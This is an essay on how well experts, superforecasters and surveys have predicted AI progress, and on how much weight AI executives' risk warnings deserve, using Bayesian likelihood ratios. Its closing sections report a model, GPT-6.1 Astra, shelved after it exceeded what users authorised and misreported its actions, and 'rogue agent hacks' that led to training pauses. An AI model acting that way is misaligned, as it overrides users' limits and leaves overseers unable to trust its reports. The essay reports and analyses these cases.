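The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about humanity's fate by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved.

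Four of the most surprising results concerned AI. Three came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

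| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, though neither group did well. If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

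All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so they were closer to one surprise than four. One surprise of this size favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the outcomes as independent.

The experts' lead may also partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. That tendency makes forecasts more accurate when a field speeds up, but less accurate when it stalls. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the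 experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score matched the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas the institute used for comparison, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. The medians may have beaten the "no change" formula, but they did not beat the trend line. A median also can't correct an error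 that nearly everyone makes, and nearly everyone made the same error about AI.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The median AI specialist in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The people who had forecast best up to 2025 did not mostly side with either group, so their views are not a reason to favor either estimate.

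The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views of the long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament found no support for the assumption that someone who predicts near-term questions well, such as next year's benchmark scores, will also be good at predicting whether AI kills everyone. This undermines the usual way of judging a warning of extinction, by whether the speaker was right about smaller and nearer things. It weakens the sceptics' case as much as the warners'. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions about world politics, and that record doesn't show that their estimate of 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%.

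But 38 questions are too few to rule out a connection between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck could also make a real correlation look smaller. If it accounted for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. Luck could easily have played that large a part, because there were only a few dozen questions, they were related, and many were about events that almost everyone correctly thought unlikely.

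The questions also tested a mixture of skills, and someone may forecast the price of hydrogen well but know nothing about AI, or the reverse. The specialists who finished were an unusual group, because about half of those who started dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Forecasts over longer periods take decades to check. *Long range subjective probability*, which examines forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons, uses questions that Philip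 Tetlock's project posed in 1988 and 1997, the last of which became resolvable in 2022.

### Enthusiasts on the year ahead

The AI Digest survey tested people much closer in outlook to those who now issue warnings. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mostly through X and the AI Digest website's newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

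Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
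| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two, too high on one and too low on two. Some of their reasons show why the advice to extend the trend is harder to follow than it sounds. On Cybench, several ignored the trend because the problems looked difficult. On SWE-bench Verified, several argued that scores rise steeply once models reach the middle of the range, and their forecasts were too high.

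They were much worse at predicting revenue and public concern than benchmark results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the fastest growth most of them assumed would have produced about $19 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

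OpenAI raised its risk ratings in three of the categories the forecasters had covered. The median forecasts had given a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. The forecast for biological and similar weapons was low because few forecasters thought models would give novices meaningful help.

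People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but weren't more accurate. Those who expected them later were very slightly more accurate, though the difference could be chance. As in the tournament, accuracy on a year of short-range forecasts didn't show who was right about the larger question.

Forecasters on other platforms had similar trouble predicting developments outside the models themselves. An analysis that Open Philanthropy published found that forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a smaller extent, economic measures. By 2025 the error on economic measures had reversed and forecasts were too low, so a listener can't correct for it by always adjusting in one direction.

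### What AI researchers expected

Tournaments attract people who like forecasting. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has instead surveyed researchers chosen only because they had published at leading AI conferences. Her surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The surveys show how much an answer about the distant future depends on the wording. Researchers answered one of two questions about when machines would surpass people. One asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, in the same sense. Both were about what would be possible, not about what employers would do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a gap of about 70 years between the answers, much as in the earlier surveys:

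| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. One possibility is that the question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and thinking of particular jobs made full automation seem further away.

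A subtler change in how the question was asked also had a large effect. Half the researchers named the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, and the other half gave the probability of this happening within a fixed number of years. The first method put such machines 17 years away, and the second put them 34 years away. The 2047 forecast is an average of the two.

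In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the milestones in the first two surveys with what AI had done by then. He was astonished by how well the 2016 respondents had done. They had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and had got the year exactly right for high-school history essays. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived sooner than they expected, and they had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. They predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and passed five more milestones, which the researchers had thought were 4 to 10 years off.

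Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, so something that seems fairly hard is "five to ten years away" whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if people had kept giving the same number of years.

After three more years, the 2022 survey of researchers looks much better than the 2016 one. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. AI arguably did so in 2026. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051, while the 2022 respondents said 2027. AI's Olympiad gold in 2025 makes the later survey's date look much closer. The 2016 survey scored well partly because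 Alexander could grade only the milestones whose forecast dates had arrived.

Researchers also misjudged their own profession. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over. The largest group of answers was computer and mathematical jobs. Three years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The 2023 respondents' date for machines that can do every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 date, after a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether they had learned from the evidence or fallen back on the habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The new date, 2047, fits that habit because it was 24 years ahead. But the answers to the narrower questions also moved earlier, by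 an average of one year, with earlier dates for 21 of the 32 that Grace had asked before, which looks like modest learning.

Researchers' estimates of catastrophe hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, the same as in 2016. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. The 5% may be a stock answer, like "30 years away", that many people give when they mean unlikely but not negligible. That seems more likely than the risk staying the same while the technology's expected arrival moved 13 years closer.

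### The panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to improve on one-off surveys. For three years, the institute will regularly question the same AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public, so that researchers can see who changes their mind and whether they were right to. The experts' first forecasts, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), implied much slower change than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

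So far AI models have exceeded the panel's forecasts of what they can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of those forecasts with the results. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted then that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that models would score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, and they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

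The FrontierMath result is evidence against the view that credentials improve forecasts. The mostly junior respondents to the AI Digest survey correctly predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months after that survey, the distinguished panel predicted a lower score for the end of 2026. Some of the gap may be because the two groups started from different reported scores.

Nearly everyone underestimated how soon AI would solve a major problem in mathematics. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Todd reports a median of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. LEAP's experts expected it sooner, with a 60% chance by 2040, and Todd himself gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes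 problem about how fluids move. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had said in 2025 that something like this was coming, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He took part in the panel he writes about, but he publishes his own misses, and the data mostly support his conclusions. However, AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend then held for eighteen months, which makes the most bullish forecasters look good whatever their reasons. Someone who always predicts acceleration will look just as bad when progress slows.

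The panel did get the social effects right. Todd says most members expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by its eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than experts did. The median forecast for when a model will complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Since the previous summer, both superforecasters and experts had raised their estimates of how important AI will be overall by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much.

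A model soon came close to even the new forecasts. The experts predicted that the longest such task a model would manage by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR, the research organisation that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

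Having the panel judge the outcome settles who decides, but it has already caused one misunderstanding. An early question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. The two differ because a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of it won't. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

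### AI 2027

Some insiders have described the future in far more detail than any survey requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. It describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research, with AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the first months of its scenario with what had happened. For each of 15 numerical predictions it calculated a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 65%. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule, and the organisation averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

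One of the misses shows how much a grade can depend on which version of a forecast is used. The length of coding task that models can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it at the start.

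At 65% of the predicted pace, something due in 12 months arrives after about 18, which is too late to pass the Tauri Group's rule (an error of at most 30% of the horizon). By the summer of 2026, AI 2027's authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At that pace the same event would arrive after 13 to 17 months, and many of the predictions would pass. That is a very good score for a detailed account of two years of AI progress. The title overstates what the authors believed, though. They wrote the scenario around the outcome they considered most likely, but their median dates were later because long delays were possible and very early arrival wasn't.

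Those medians have moved both later and earlier. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff contributed to the original timeline, tracks forecasts of when an AI will be able to do any coding task the best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median to late 2029 and Lifland had moved his to early 2032. In April both moved about a year and a half earlier, because coding agents had impressed them and the length of task that models could complete was now doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would need to be. FutureSearch, which had forecast 2032 from the start, moved to 2031.

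Forecasters who move their dates both earlier and later are probably responding to evidence, since someone who was only postponing a failed prediction would always move it later. But if a few months of news can shift a forecaster's date by 18 months, the original uncertainty was never much smaller than that, and listeners should read "2027" or "2029" with that margin in mind.

FutureSearch was also struck by how many events in the scenario had real counterparts. The best example is hacking. In the scenario, training AI to code also makes it a good hacker, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software as a by-product of general improvement. Other matches are looser. The scenario has officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027, which FutureSearch compares with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate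 all of Anthropic a supply chain risk. That decision would not have counted as a match under criteria fixed in advance. China has a leading part in the story but had done little that matched it.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI, meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Two years later, three of his eight main predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were not yet due.

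| Prediction | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms will each add about half an order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Investment will climb towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projections |
| Open models will fade, and secret algorithms will give America a lasting lead | Wrong |
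| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government will start its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An explosion of AI progress in 2027–29 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence and decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's successful predictions were the ones an insider was best placed to make. He knew how quickly models had improved with more computing power and roughly how much the companies meant to buy, and he projected both forward. His failed prediction depended on what people outside his old company would do. In mid-2026, the best open models, mostly Chinese, were three to six months behind the leading American ones and far cheaper. The very best models are still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their secrets so that rivals could not catch up, and rivals who are only months behind have largely caught up without those secrets.

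How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is graded. Aschenbrenner had sketched annual AI revenue of about $100 billion by 2026. That looked well out of reach in the spring, but OpenAI and Anthropic passed it in July, if their sales can be counted together.

### Where inside knowledge helps

Experts have had an advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do over the next one to three years, but it may not last. In 2022, they gave 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters to the progress that occurred, but by 2026 superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Anyone can plot the scores that companies publish, and careful outsiders can also get help from AI, which has nearly caught up with people at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting bots by too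 little to rule out chance.

The tests provide little evidence on whether access to secret models improves forecasts, because most of the "experts" in them are academics or researchers who know the field well but have seen the same released products as everyone else. Before April 2026, people inside Anthropic knew what Mythos could do and outsiders didn't. Such access gives insiders an advantage of weeks or months on questions about the next model, but it should add little weight to their forecasts about 2036. Listeners tend to give it more weight than that, since in experiments people rate information more highly when they believe it is secret.

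Specialists and generalists have both failed to predict dates more than a few years away. Specialists' knowledge has helped even less in forecasting social effects, which depend on customers, voters and foreign governments. The AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks, but they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached, and they expected public alarm that didn't come. Forecasts of catastrophe have no track record, and the people with the best short-run scores disagree with one another about the risk.

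The heads of AI companies seldom take part in forecasting studies. Todd could judge them only by their public remarks, which were on subjects they had chosen and usually didn't include a probability. LEAP includes people from industry, but it reports the median of its experts' forecasts rather than any chief executive's answers. Nobody has the data to tell whether Amodei and Altman forecast better or worse than the median panellist.

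## How much weight a warning deserves

Nobody has scored the heads of AI companies as forecasters, and forecasts of extinction can't be scored yet, but listeners still have to decide how much to believe these warnings. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, how much a warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger depends on the **likelihood ratio**. This is how many times more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Most arguments about whether to trust Amodei or Hinton are about the size of this ratio.

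### A speaker who often warns and one who seldom does

Suppose a listener gives some danger a 5% chance of being real, and an executive who warns readily would speak up 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Out of 1,000 such dangers, he would warn of about 45 of the 50 real ones and 570 of the 950 others. Only about 45 of his 615 warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 5% to about 7%.

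An engineer who dislikes publicity would warn with probability 0.6 if a danger were real and 0.06 if it weren't. If 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, she would warn, on average, about 30 of those and 57 of the other 950. About 35% of her warnings would be correct, so her warning should raise a listener's estimate that a danger is real from 5% to about 35%.

| | Executive | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
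| Chance of warning if the danger is real | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of warning if it is not | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Listener's belief after a warning | 7.3% | 34.5% |
| Listener's belief after silence | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 1.5 to 19 for the executive and 10 to 19 for the engineer. The engineer misses more real dangers than the executive, but her warnings are stronger evidence because she rarely gives a false one. The executive's silence is stronger evidence of safety than hers, because he would usually have warned of a real danger.

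The listener's starting estimate matters as much as who gives the warning. A listener who began at 0.1% would reach only about 1% after hearing the engineer, so two people with different starting estimates can hear the same warning, reason correctly and still disagree.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones for a particular person, but they help clarify objections such as "Amodei would say that anyway." Someone who says this is claiming that he would be about as likely to warn if there were no danger as if there were, which would move the ratio towards 1.

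### Ten speakers, one piece of evidence

If ten executives like the one above warned independently, the listener could multiply their ratios. Ten ratios of 1.5 give about 58, which would raise the listener's probability from 5% to 75%. But if all ten are passing on the same alarming test result, either all ten warn or none does, so their warnings together count the same as one and should raise the probability only to 7%. If the ten drew on two unrelated pieces of evidence, the combined ratio would be 2.25 and the probability would rise to about 11%.

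Real speakers fall somewhere in between. Additional speakers make it more certain that the test result exists and that people who understand it find it alarming. But we can't learn more from them than a competent reader would learn from the result itself.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a staff letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, has 1,386 signatories, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,386 separate judgements would be. Of the 1,134 who had signed by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and colleagues use the same unreleased models, read the same internal reports and talk to each other. Their agreement is still stronger evidence than one person's judgement, since the two companies compete and their staff see different models. The letter also claims little. It calls runaway progress "a real risk" and says that the size of the acceleration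 is hard to predict, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to a probability of disaster.

A warning gains more support from evidence gathered by a different method than from another signature. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. This estimate supports Amodei's first reason for wanting a slowdown and comes from outside the company, though it relies on Anthropic's data. Agreement among sceptics should also count for less when they are quoting one another.

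### The case that warnings serve the speaker

Frightening people about a product can help sell it. An executive who warns that the company's next model might be able to take over the internet is also telling investors that it will be extremely capable.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that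 it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Amodei's own writing supports the critics' point about recruitment. In his November essay, he says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He presents this as a way to make rivals copy good behaviour, and it may well do that, but his account also means that a reputation for worrying about AI risk helps Anthropic attract scarce engineers.

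A second motive is regulation that favors the speaker's own company. Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because governments would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He is particularly scathing about the plan to place outside evaluators inside each company. He asks who would pay them, and expects that if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they would apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

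Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when Amodei published his September warning, and the sale raised $81 billion ten weeks later. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves in court, and lawyers would probably have wanted it there anyway.

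Karpf writes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. This is a better argument than an accusation of fraud because it doesn't require a conspiracy. People voice a sincere belief sooner and more often when they benefit from it, and they are slower to notice evidence against it. Such a speaker will give more warnings about dangers that aren't real, which lowers the likelihood ratio of their warnings.

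The likelihood ratio can't reasonably fall below 1. If Amodei would have warned whatever the facts, his warning is not evidence either way, and a listener who thought the danger was 5% likely should still think so. Many people treat a self-interested warning as a sign that the danger is made up, which would make sense only if he were more likely to warn when the danger was imaginary than when it was real.

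### The case that warnings cost the speaker

A company that wanted protection from regulation would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that comply from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's contrary view that federal law should be mainly a floor that states can exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a company's models, including those it uses only internally.

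It is easy to support a law that doesn't exist, and the Center for AI Safety's charge about lobbying is that Anthropic behaves differently when a real bill appears. The evidence on exempting small companies is also mixed. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. That is hard to reconcile with a plot to crush small competitors, but startups dispute that the threshold spares them the extra work.

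Warnings also add to public hostility towards AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that fears about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. AI companies need towns to accept their data centres, and warnings that AI might kill people are unlikely to help.

Most of the industry behaves as if warnings were bad for business. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips and who has perhaps gained more than anyone from excitement about AI, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, more of the people selling it would talk that way.

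People with nothing to sell have also given these warnings. Turing and Wiener gave theirs before there was an AI industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Academics and heads of non-profits have motives too, since alarm brings them attention and donations, but a stock market listing can't explain what Hinton says. Each motive can explain the warnings of only one kind of speaker. The speakers' arguments overlap heavily, though, so they are far from independent.

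*The MisAnthropic Statement* is poor evidence that the danger is hype. It criticizes Anthropic for building something the company's leaders admit is dangerous, and the signatories agree on very little else. Some, such as Roman Yampolskiy, think the risk is much greater than Amodei does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Other signatories want AI built as fast as possible. Some have commercial interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs an AI company called River AI.

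Commercial motives explain the timing of Amodei's warnings and his choice of remedies better than they explain his belief in the risk. He was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Listeners should therefore be most sceptical of the parts of a warning that favour the speaker's own company, such as the claim that it is safer for Anthropic to build powerful AI than for someone else to.

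### Acts that cost something

Economists call an act a **costly signal** when someone who didn't believe what they were saying would lose a lot by doing it. Such an act is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker may still be wrong. Suppose an insider proves beyond doubt that she believes in a danger, and that insiders like her come to believe in 70% of the dangers that are real and 30% of those that aren't. Her belief is then about 2.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so a listener who thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real should raise that to about 11%. A larger sacrifice shouldn't raise the estimate further, because her sincerity is already certain and the remaining doubt is about insiders' judgement.

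Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave up his equity ten weeks before the largest share sale on record. Few people would do that to support a story they didn't believe, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. But Anthropic employs more than 5,000 people. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of quitting in alarm in a given year when there was nothing to be alarmed about, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. One public resignation from a company that size is therefore unsurprising whether or not the danger is real, but twenty in a month would be much stronger evidence of danger.

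Coxon claims that OpenAI and Anthropic are more focused on beating each other and foreign rivals than on safety (PBS, 2026). His three years inside the two companies qualify him to judge that, but they are weaker grounds for predicting what will happen by 2030.

Staying is harder to interpret. Critics often say that if Anthropic's leaders believed their own warnings, they would stop. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes Coxon himself on why they don't: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put rough numbers on this. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI first and 60% when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by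 stopping alone. One can doubt that 20-point gap, which is convenient for Anthropic. But a sincere company that believed in it would continue, and so would a cynical one, so Anthropic's decision to continue is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had earlier described Astra as state of the art at software engineering, cybersecurity and much else. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported its actions honestly.

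Shelving a finished model a few weeks before its launch is expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI deserves a fair bit of credit for it, though he objects to a private company making that decision. There are two reasons to give OpenAI somewhat less credit. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so even a company with no interest in safety might have held it back to avoid angering customers. The loss was also temporary, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The decision is still good evidence for the narrow claim that developers can't yet reliably stop capable models from deceiving people and exceeding their instructions, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to wish that claim were false.

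Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after the break-ins it disclosed in July. OpenAI had announced a similar pause first. These pauses are weaker signals than they look, because almost any company would want to be seen to stop after a public embarrassment.

The Anthropic training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November seems to be stronger evidence, since he said no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, from November to January. He called a six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and he said the delay would continue if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

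Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The project's dates for advanced AI have moved by a year and a half within a few months, but this estimate should be steadier. It compares two runs of one model, with and without the delay, so many of the model's errors will affect both runs and cancel out.

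Those two to three days measure how much the delay helps safety. Whether the delay is a costly signal depends on its cost to Anthropic, which nobody outside the company can quantify. Shipping the next model six weeks late could be expensive even if it hardly makes the world safer. It could also be cheap if, as another LessWrong commenter wondered, Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

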